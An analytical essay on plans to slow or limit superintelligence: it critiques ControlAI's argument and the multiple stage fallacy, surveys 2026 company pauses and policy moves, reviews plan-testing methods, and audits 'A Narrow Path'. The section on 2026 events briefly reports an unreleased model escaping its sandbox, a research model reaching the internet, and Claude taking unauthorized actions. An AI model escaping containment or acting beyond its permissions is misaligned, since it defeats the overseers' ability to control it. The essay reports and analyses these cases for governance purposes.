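Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, and says so at the start. He names three disasters that any plan must avoid: war between nuclear powers, a misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a "singleton", a single decision-maker with permanent control of the world. He thinks competition makes all three likely because it is always rational for each company or state to cut one more corner, which probably won't cause a catastrophe but may well determine who wins. He calls any plan that fails under this pressure "completely useless".

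He then argues that other people's plans fail. Technical safety research fails because every method that makes AI easier to steer also makes it more capable. Trusting a responsible company fails because a government, or a manipulative leader, will take over the project before it is finished. Racing to win fails on all three counts. He proposes global coordination together with mass awareness of the danger. He says this is very difficult, and that he won't try hard to argue for it in this essay.

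Competition would also put pressure on a treaty, because a state that could gain permanent control of the world by cheating would have a strong reason to cheat. Amadori wants broad public support because officials who push for a slowdown without it will "simply get purged". That may work where voters can remove a government, but he doesn't explain how public support would help in China. Whoever could stop every AI project in the world would also hold a great deal of power. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the first members of the governing council are the United States and China, who would decide together what everyone else may build.

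Amadori could reply that an essay can't cover everything, and ControlAI has made its positive case elsewhere, including in the plan *A Narrow Path*. He also disclosed his employer and admitted the difficulty. He could also argue that the other plans have to work while everyone is competing, whereas a treaty would remove the competition if it worked. He wants all sides to always know that nobody is trying to build superintelligence, and then to allow careful development under joint supervision.

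The plans do differ in this way, but only once a treaty is in force. Governments are still competing while they negotiate one, and they compete again whenever one suspects another of cheating. Amadori examines whether his rivals' plans could reach their goal, but he mostly considers his own as if its goal had already been reached.

Ruling out rival plans also doesn't make the remaining one likely to succeed. Suppose four plans each have a 2 per cent chance of success, and someone shows that three of them can't work. The fourth still has a 2 per cent chance. It is now the best plan available, which is a good reason to work on it, as Amadori does. Elimination would make it probable only if one of the four had to succeed, which isn't guaranteed.

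### What the charge leaves open

A conclusion can be true even if its advocate wanted it to be. Smoke alarms do save lives, though the companies that sell them profit when people believe it. An advocate's stake matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the draft treaty, and everyone will be able to see whether Aschenbrenner's dates were right. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely depends partly on what Anthropic sees inside its own models, so his commercial interest is a good reason to want evaluators who have full access and are paid by someone other than Anthropic.

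It is often impossible to tell whether an advocate's views or their job came first. Amadori presents his job at ControlAI as a result of his views, and that may well be true. A group can also become one-sided without anyone in it reasoning badly, because people join organisations they agree with and then mostly hear from colleagues who joined for the same reason.

Shared assumptions can also narrow advocates' choices, because people who take the future as given will find that only a few policies fit it, whatever they want. *The Stories We Govern By* compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement of research principles by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. The paper argues that each camp treats AI's course as largely settled, and that this pushes the first toward central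 control, the second toward rejecting regulation, and some scholars in the third toward seeing reform as futile. The comparison is only suggestive, because it uses one text per camp.

Technical researchers, like campaigners, can be accused of working backward from the policy they already prefer. Amadori observes that many hopeful plans are convenient for people who already work on AI, because the plans tell them to keep doing their jobs. An alignment researcher who concludes that the world needs more alignment research has a financial interest in that conclusion, as does a campaigner who concludes that the research is useless and the world needs more campaigning. It is fair to ask both what result would make them recommend somebody else's work. The researcher's answer could be a method that keeps passing tests on weak models and failing on stronger ones, and the campaigner's could be several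 years in which governments fully understood the danger and still refused to sign an agreement.

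## Can the claim that a plan is impossible be motivated too?

People who oppose a plan also have a stake in whether it seems possible. An AI company that wants to keep building, an investor who owns its shares and an official who dislikes regulation all benefit if the public thinks a slowdown could never work. Calling it impossible lets them avoid saying whether they would want it if it were possible. Anyone who finds a pause undesirable, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic does, has a reason to be less critical of evidence that it is infeasible. A sceptic can stop looking after finding one weak step, just as an advocate can stop after finding one route to the goal.

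Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* that AI companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. If he is right, some of the people who call a slowdown impossible helped make it impossible.

### How a list of steps can sink any plan

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent, and he won the nomination.

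Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to name a general error. The error is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply them and trust the small result. Yudkowsky thinks people judge each stage as it looks today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. He thinks they also overlook ways around a stage and avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent, so every added stage lowers the total. He adds that a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more stages.

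Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. It also accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. One surprising win can't show that 2 per cent was wrong, but the markets' 75 per cent is fairly good evidence that 50 per cent was too low for each late stage.

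The same dispute can arise over the invented plan for a verified limit on AI training by 2030. If S1 to S6 stand for its six steps (decision, text, equipment, laws, inspectors and no large covert project), the chance that all of them happen is

P(all six) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × … × P(S6 | S1 to S5).

Nobody can reasonably dispute this rule. A sceptic who treats the six steps as independent and gives each a 70 per cent chance gets about 12 per cent for the whole plan. An advocate might accept 70 per cent for the leaders' decision but reply that if two heads of government have really decided to negotiate, something has frightened them or changed politics at home. Each later step might then be 90 per cent likely, which gives the plan a chance of about 41 per cent. The two disagree only about the conditional probabilities.

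| Assumption | Chance that all six steps happen |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 70% chance, independent of the others | 12% |
| The leaders' decision has a 70% chance, and each later step then has 90% | 41% |
| Every step has a 90% chance | 53% |
| A sceptic splits each step in two and gives all twelve parts 70% | 1% |
| The leaders' decision has a 10% chance, and each later step then has 90% | 6% |
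| Separate judgments, in order: 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95%, 60% | 23% |

Even an optimist who gives every step 90 per cent ends up with little better than an even chance.

You can't work out a plan's chance of success just from how likely each step looks today. If each of six steps has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all six happen could be anything from zero to 70 per cent. It would be 70 per cent if all six depended on a single cause, such as a frightening accident, so that either all of them happened or none did.

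Both sides can skew the estimate by how they divide the plan into steps. A sceptic can split "both states pass the law" into a committee vote, a Senate vote, a signature and a court challenge. Splitting shouldn't change the total, but the twelve parts would have to average 93 per cent to reproduce the advocate's 41 per cent. Few people give twelve estimates that high, so the total tends to come out lower. An advocate can do the reverse by merging the text, the equipment, the laws and the inspectors into one step called "implementation" and giving it 80 per cent.

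An advocate can also assume that the leaders' decision makes every later step more likely, when it helps only some of them. The decision makes a law more likely, but engineers would still have to work out how to build a device that a rival's experts can't fool. The decision may even make a covert project more likely, since a government that plans to cheat has a reason to sign. The 23 per cent in the table comes from judging the decision's effect on each step separately.

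Listing alternative routes can also inflate a plan's chances. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one works. But if all ten need Beijing's agreement, and that has a 10 per cent chance, the total can't exceed 10 per cent.

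A plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely necessary step, so a sceptic with a strong case can name that step and defend a low probability for it without multiplying the probabilities of all the steps.

### Should anyone still count steps?

Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether. His most scornful example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. Kaufman, who writes as jefftk (2016), answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities had been conditional. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up. He admitted one mistake, which was that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone came to a 75 per cent chance of failure.

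Kaufman thinks that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy. He adds that businesses multiply the rates at each stage of a purchase and get fairly good estimates of how many customers will complete it. But businesses have thousands of past customers to count, while nobody has a record of verified limits on AI.

Dropping the method would also leave the opposite mistake unchecked. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses a reported tendency not to multiply the chances in a chain of independent events, which makes a long plan look much too likely. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post also complained that naming a fallacy lets people dismiss any list of steps without arguing against it. Setting a threshold first, as Kaufman does, is a better safeguard. Someone who doubts a treaty could say in advance how likely it would have to be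 to deserve support, and then do the calculation.

A plan may also not need every step that its critics assume. Sceptics of an American slowdown usually count China's agreement as a required step. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questioned this, estimating that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't closely follow American ones. That supports Daniel Kokotajlo's case for regulating at home first. Limits on American companies' computing power would take away a sizeable part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If so, the United States could slow down without a deal, though a limit that binds both countries, as in the invented plan, would still need one.

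### Reasons to aim at an unlikely goal

A plan with a 6 per cent chance may still be worth working on. Scott Alexander, who took from Milton Friedman the idea of having a plan ready for a crisis, asks critics of *AI 2040* in his Astral Codex Ten essay to think hard about what else the government would do once a crisis was evident, and whether they would prefer that. He also says the scenario is meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good.

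But frightened officials in a crisis are likely to choose whatever plan is available and easiest for them, rather than the best one. The comparison with a floor can also be unfair, because it sets a modest retraining scheme that could pass next year against a vision of 2040 that probably won't come true.

A goal can also change the behaviour it depends on. In the earlier game between two countries, restraint was the better choice only if each country saw at least a two-thirds chance that the other would hold back. If a public commitment raised that estimate from 60 to 70 per cent, restraint would become the better choice even if nothing else changed. Amodei describes a similar effect, on a smaller scale, among companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested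 in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. This kind of influence also works only on people who care what others do.

Claiming that a plan is impossible can also help make it impossible. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will never slow down has more reason to race, which makes it less likely that either will slow down.

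The last defence comes from card games. A player who will lose unless one particular card turns up should play as if it will, because their choices make no difference if it doesn't. Players call this playing to their outs. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion argued for putting most effort into the unlikely futures "in which we get lucky", and estimated the chance of extinction or lost control at 98 per cent if AI research carries on much as before.

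The argument is sound if the player really is losing. Suppose one card in 40 would win the game, a 2.5 per cent chance, but cautious play would win 30 per cent of the time. A player who wrongly thought the game was lost and played for that card would cut their chance of winning by 27.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks ordinary regulation has a fair chance of preventing disaster shouldn't plan like the commenter.

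Effort is also limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's work by a small team could raise the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of a transparency law by 2 points. If the treaty is worth 100 and the law 10, the expected value of the work is 0.1 for the treaty and 0.2 for the law. The treaty would have to be worth more than 200 to be the better use of the team's time. An advocate who says only that the stakes are enormous leaves out how much difference the work would make.

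With a fallback, a country loses less by trying for an unlikely goal. Lifland and his colleagues recommend that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would still give up part of its lead, and somebody would have to recognise when the talks had failed.

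### Which steps moved in 2026

In June 2026 Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who had advised Meta, said that a global pause would have seemed "totally non-credible" until recently, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. He remained sceptical, especially about Chinese companies and openly released models, but thought a narrower deal to delay consumer releases might be possible. By October, The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) was arguing that a slowdown would help most firms, which have barely used the AI they already have. Sceptics who are certain that businesses would oppose a slowdown may be wrong about many of them.

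Workers at the AI companies acted first. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that others do too. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and they agreed with the sceptics that every company and country is under pressure not to be the first to do so.

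Two companies then did pause some training. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause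 over security concerns*.

So the claim that no leading company would ever stop training voluntarily was wrong. But each company paused to repair its own security and decided for itself when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that the pauses stay short because rivals can win a company's customers, investors and researchers every week that it waits. OpenAI's safety rules say that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

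Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a different objection to Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The blogger accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In June the same blogger had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge because it depended on every rival slowing too. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, and the blogger now objects that it is short and impossible to check. Both complaints are fair, but a sceptic who finds a new fault each time should say what would count as a real pause. One test could be whether an outside evaluator confirms both the planned date and the actual one.

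Governments moved the least. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Three days earlier, according to CBS News, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His statement is consistent with the accord, since a company can pass every audit and still race. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees the question of who audits the auditors as a giant loophole, though her firm sells such assessments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

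| Claim that something would never happen | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies' own staff would not ask for ways to slow down | Wrong: 1,171 signed |
| A leading company would not stop training voluntarily | Wrong, but the pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks |
| Companies would not accept outside checks | Partly wrong: they agreed to audits, but no law requires them |
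| Rival companies would not slow down together | Still true |
| Washington would not limit the pace of AI | Still true |
| The United States and China would not limit training | Still true: they have agreed only to talk and to share warnings |

The steps that moved were ones a company could take alone by giving up some weeks or some money. None of the steps that needed rivals to bind one another moved, though OpenAI tried to start on one in late November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it published figures on how the first stage of its training had improved over time and proposed that its rivals do the same as a way of pacing. It released two new models during the same period.

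A sceptic should therefore consider audits and short pauses more likely, but has little reason yet to think the same of the invented plan's first step. The accord's deadlines will soon provide another test. On 3 December the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

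## What can an outside review of a plan expose?

The external auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will compare each company's controls with written standards. Policy plans have no agreed standards, so reviewers have borrowed methods from business, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Several of these methods make people less sure of a plan, but there is much less evidence that they help people judge plans better.

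### Writing the plan out as a story

Scenario scrutiny tests a policy by writing a detailed, plausible story in which someone carries it out, repeatedly asking what happens next. In the October 2025 essay that set out the method, the AI Futures Project called it "a big red flag" if a writer can't produce a story in which the policy solves the hard problems. Producing such a story is much weaker evidence that the policy would work. The group says a client wouldn't hire a builder merely for submitting drawings and cost estimates, but can fairly turn away a bidder who has none.

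The essay describes six faults that a story can bring out:

- The proposal is only an appeal to values nobody opposes. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of very capable AI may find, on starting the story, that they have no idea who would run the project.
- It rests on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but an AI that can do all office work could also do many of the jobs for which governments would retrain people.
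- Nobody has followed the consequences through. A country that "beats China" might lead by a year, and the people who want this seldom say what it should do with the year.
- Somebody in the story acts against their own interests for no stated reason.
- Two parts of the plan contradict each other, as when *AI 2040* needed verification equipment that did not exist yet.
- The policy misses the main problem. Suppose a company isn't sure that its best AI is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes companies pay for the harm their AI does might have prevented some earlier mistakes, but it doesn't get the company out of this position.

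The essay suggests looking for actors who ignore their interests by asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. In the invented plan for a verified limit by 2030, a reviewer could ask this about the day inspectors arrive at the declared data centres. An AI company that still wanted to train a large model would probably start looking for sites too small to declare. The plan's author then has to explain why the company wouldn't, or change the plan.

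One reader objected that leaders don't consistently follow their country's interests, and that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could shift Donald Trump's AI policy without changing either country's incentives. The essay allows for this if the writer states why an actor behaves oddly. But a writer could use a leader's temperament to justify any behaviour, including an awkward step in the plan.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks to writing scenarios. Readers get stuck on details, partly because it's hard to show in a story which parts the author is sure of. A busy official can't absorb a scenario as fast as a list of principles. Writing a detailed story can also make the writer overconfident, and it can anchor them on one future that was never very likely. To counter the last two problems, the group invites outside readers and writes several scenarios. Outside readers do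 help; for example, a blogger noticed that *AI 2040* had no procedure for settling disputes. But nobody seems to have compared policies that went through scenario scrutiny with policies that didn't.

### Supposing that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning.

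Collins describes the procedure in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including impolite ones. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one military project, a team member who had been silent until then said that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to know of a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

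Klein's article cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out that the researchers counted the reasons without checking their quality. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons, some of which may have been bad.

The best-known test of the premortem itself is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Everyone then wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

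Later experiments found a similar drop in confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan to handle a security breach by having everyone change their email password. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between working alone and working in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

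People may also learn the wrong lesson from imagining failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, but they also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and no more likely to act to improve their results. A treaty advocate could likewise list external causes ("Beijing refused", "the president lost the election") and decide that the plan needs no changes. Those causes would often be the right ones, since the advocate controls so little, but the advocate would still overlook a badly designed inspection scheme.

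### When lower confidence is an improvement

Suppose someone gives a plan a chance f of succeeding when its true chance is p. If we score the forecast by its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the average error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can reduce only the first part. Suppose a premortem lowers the forecast f from 80 to 60 per cent. If the true chance p is 30 per cent, the first part falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If p is 85 per cent, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625. The lower forecast helps only when p is below 70 per cent.

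A useful review method should lower confidence more for bad plans than for good ones. Veinott and colleagues tested premortems on a single imaginary plan, so their experiment can't show whether premortems do this. Large policy plans are usually less likely to succeed than their planners think, so lowering confidence in all of them equally probably helps on average, but it won't help anyone choose between two plans.

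One experiment did compare the risks people found with what had happened in a real case. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose study Collins describes, divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, a scenario based on the real case. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real case. Army cadets who planned timed field exercises with premortems also committed fewer fouls than cadets who used the standard military procedure, and their planning took no longer. These results are more encouraging than those of the confidence studies, but the tasks were short and the teams understood them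 well.

Intelligence agencies have used structured methods for longer, with little demonstrated gain in accuracy. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst lists all the plausible explanations, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method in 2018 with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just trained in it. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 per cent, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 per cent.

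That experiment tested one method on one artificial problem, so it is weak evidence about whether structured methods help people notice a missing step. But it suggests that reviewers should write down their estimates separately and average them, instead of settling on one number through discussion.

### Looking for the assumptions that hold the plan up

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners had lost the enemy they had planned against. James Dewar, who led the work, explained it in a 2002 book. The method looks for load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would make the whole plan fail, and works in five steps. The reviewer

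1. lists what the plan assumes, including things it doesn't state;
2. picks out the load-bearing assumptions that could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime;
3. names signposts, events that would show that one of them was failing;
4. looks for shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail;
5. looks for hedging actions, which prepare for the case in which it fails anyway.

The invented plan, for example, assumes that each government will still want the limit after its leader changes. The American part of this assumption is load-bearing and vulnerable, since a presidential election falls in 2028. One signpost would be a leading candidate promising to scrap the deal. Negotiators could shape the outcome by bringing senators from both parties into the talks. As a hedge, the government could fund inspection equipment that would still be useful for purely domestic rules.

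This method suits backcasts because it focuses on what has to stay true, which backcasts tend to cover least, rather than on whether the goal will be reached. The first step is the hard one because the most important assumptions are often ones that everyone involved shares. The published case for the method consists mostly of worked examples, and there seems to be no controlled experiment comparing plans that went through it with plans that didn't.

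### Letting other people play the rivals

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and decide in turns what each would do. Someone other than the author plays Beijing and pursues its goals, so the author doesn't have to imagine them alone. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because players who pursue the goals of their roles tend to produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium. The group ran about 25 such exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its earlier forecast of a race to superintelligence.

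Role-playing has done fairly well in tests of accuracy. In 2005 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green reported on eight real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Students who acted out the roles reached the same decision as the real parties about 60 per cent of the time. Other students who only predicted the outcome, and experts in game theory, were right about 30 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. But Green's participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, and most of the conflicts were much smaller than a contest over superintelligence.

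For AI, the fullest published results come from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described patterns from 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races made the simulated world less stable, players often made international agreements that then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns are the impressions of the people who ran the games, who had no comparison group, and whoever writes a game's rules decides in advance how dangerous a race will be. The games can show that sensible people will strain an agreement under pressure, but not how often governments would do so.

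Organisers can also overrule an inconvenient result. In 2002 the American armed forces held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them, then attacked its fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking sixteen ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and continued because thousands of troops still had other things to rehearse. Van Riper stepped down, complaining that the rest of the game followed a script in which his side had to lose.

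### Adding history to a backcast

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a seven-hour workshop in Washington that tried to make backcasting more realistic by adding history. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, whose 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress.

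The organisers supplied two happy futures set in 2045. In one, a system that gathers billions of opinions makes direct democracy possible, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. In the other, people with and without AI implants live in harmony. Each breakout group took one future and imagined writing a bestseller about how the world got there. A journalist then interviewed each group's spokesperson as if they were the book's author.

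Over lunch, the organisers presented three case studies, on technologies that displaced workers, on investment booms and crashes, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The groups then reworked their pathways. Lempert and colleagues report that the discussions moved from criticising the scenarios and sketching familiar pathways in the morning to broader questions in the afternoon, such as whether governments have enough expertise to regulate AI. They credit the case studies with much of this shift.

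The record also leaves room for doubt about how much the history helped. Participants made most of their direct criticisms before they heard any of it. In the morning they doubted that technology would raise productivity so much, noted that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060, and asked who would decide which people got implants. After lunch they questioned the scenarios less and talked more about policy. The discussion might well have broadened in a second session on the same topic without any history, and there was no comparison group to test this. The organisers acknowledge that they made no formal evaluation. They suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing workshops with and without case studies.

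### An audit of *A Narrow Path*

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent AI from causing human extinction. It grew out of earlier proposals, including Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), which called for a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI under democratic oversight and for a global cap on the computing power used in training. ControlAI wrote the 2024 plan as a backcast, assuming that AI might cause extinction and asking what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years.

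The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, is supposed to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It has four conditions:

- AIs do not improve other AIs.
- No AI can break out of its environment.
- Nobody builds "unbounded" AIs, whose abilities people cannot predict and limit in advance.
- AI systems stay below a superhuman level of general ability.

National regulators would license large models, mainly according to the computing power used in training. They could shut down projects, prosecute individuals, and dissolve a company and auction its assets. A treaty would commit other countries to the same limits. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions would keep the limits from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue projects, and a joint laboratory called GUARD would do research. In Phase 2, Flourishing, people would develop a science of measuring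 intelligence and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that they could build transformative AI and keep control of it. ControlAI's summary gives a target period only for Phase 0.

ControlAI says that the measures should achieve this "with correct execution", which leaves open how likely correct execution is. The table applies the questions for finding miracle steps and the questions about time and resistance to the plan. The entries on timing, resistance and earlier cases are judgments based mainly on history, and ControlAI might dispute some of them.

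| Step | Who must act | Why they would | How long it takes | What has worked on a smaller scale | Who would resist | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries ban dangerous kinds of AI and license large models | Legislatures, above all in the United States and China | Fear of disaster, pressure from voters | Years: the EU's AI Act took more than three to pass | Laws against cloning human beings | AI companies and their investors | Development moves to countries without the law |
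| Regulators stop AIs from improving AIs | New national agencies | Legal duty | Unknown until someone defines the offence | Nothing close | Any company that uses AI to write its code | Progress speeds up inside licensed companies |
| States sign a treaty with the same limits | At least the two leading powers | Shared fear of losing control | Nine months of formal talks on ozone, twelve years on chemical weapons | Agreement in 2026 to share warnings, which limits nothing | Whichever power thinks it can win | Countries with national laws fall behind and repeal them |
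| The limits hold for 20 years | Every later government | Inspections and penalties | 20 years, by design | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, though North Korea left | Governments that catch up, firms with cheaper methods | The race resumes with better chips |
| International institutions and a joint laboratory take over | Treaty members | A share of the benefits and of control | No period in the summary | CERN, the shared European physics laboratory | States that want their own AI | The limits depend on national regulators alone |
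| Researchers learn to build powerful AI that people control | Scientists whom the members fund | It is the purpose of the delay | Unknown | Proofs about small programs | Few people openly | The limits continue, or people take the risk |

The weakest entries are spread across several rows. The ban on AIs improving AIs has an actor but no agreed meaning. The treaty has a precise purpose, but the reason for signing it depends on how frightened two governments are. The last step is an open research problem even if everything else works. If it isn't solved, the limits continue, which makes the 20-year row more important.

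#### What critics found

starship006 (2024) called most of the Phase 0 conditions reasonable and the ban on AIs improving AIs extreme. ControlAI would let an AI write trivial functions and correct typos, but not play "a major role" in improving other AIs. The critic replied that programmers already have an assistant write a whole function and then edit it, so nobody can say where the major role begins. A strict line would be too unpopular to pass and a loose one would be useless, and AI companies would have every reason to push against either. The critic preferred a cheaper plan that concentrates on whether people can control the AIs they use.

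ControlAI answered a similar complaint by saying that the rule covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and exempts software that people write. A reader pointed out that this still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. In October 2024 the rule would have restricted an early practice, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting an AI "research intern" as a finished milestone, so a government would have to take away tools the companies depend on.

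In June 2025 Apart Research, a non-profit that runs short research events on AI safety, organised a policy sprint to test ControlAI's plan. In the project *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson (2025) went through the six policies of Phase 0 one by one and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about AI abilities, too little incentive for states to sign and no planning for rare, extreme events.

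Another entrant examined how the plan would work in China. The plan calls for regulators who are independent of politicians, which China's political system doesn't provide. Local officials would also have to enforce rules against AI companies that bring their region growth and prestige. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution after 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. One possible solution comes from China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside agencies that are competent but not independent. The entrant's most damaging point is that the plan doesn't deal with states that break the treaty until Phase 1, when the treaty is already in force, but a government would want to know how the treaty handles cheats before signing it.

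ControlAI has since put much of its effort into getting legislators to act, the step that the table shows as least secure. Its 2025 *Direct Institutional Plan* calls for informing politicians directly about the danger and asking them to support a ban. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a real achievement for a small group, and it adds a little support for the table's first row. But this backing didn't produce a law, and British legislators can't ban superintelligence in the two countries where the leading companies are.

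### What reviewers overlook

Reviewers often come from the author's circle. Most participants in the RAND workshop already had some connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute. People who spend a weekend attacking a plan to stop superintelligence usually believe that superintelligence is a danger, so they can criticise the details harshly without questioning that premise. *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could end humanity, while participants in the Washington workshop, whose organisers had asked them to set aside existential risk, argued that AI would not be as transformational as some expect. Either group could review its own plan without noticing that the other had rejected its starting point. Swapping reviewers could reveal this with little effort.

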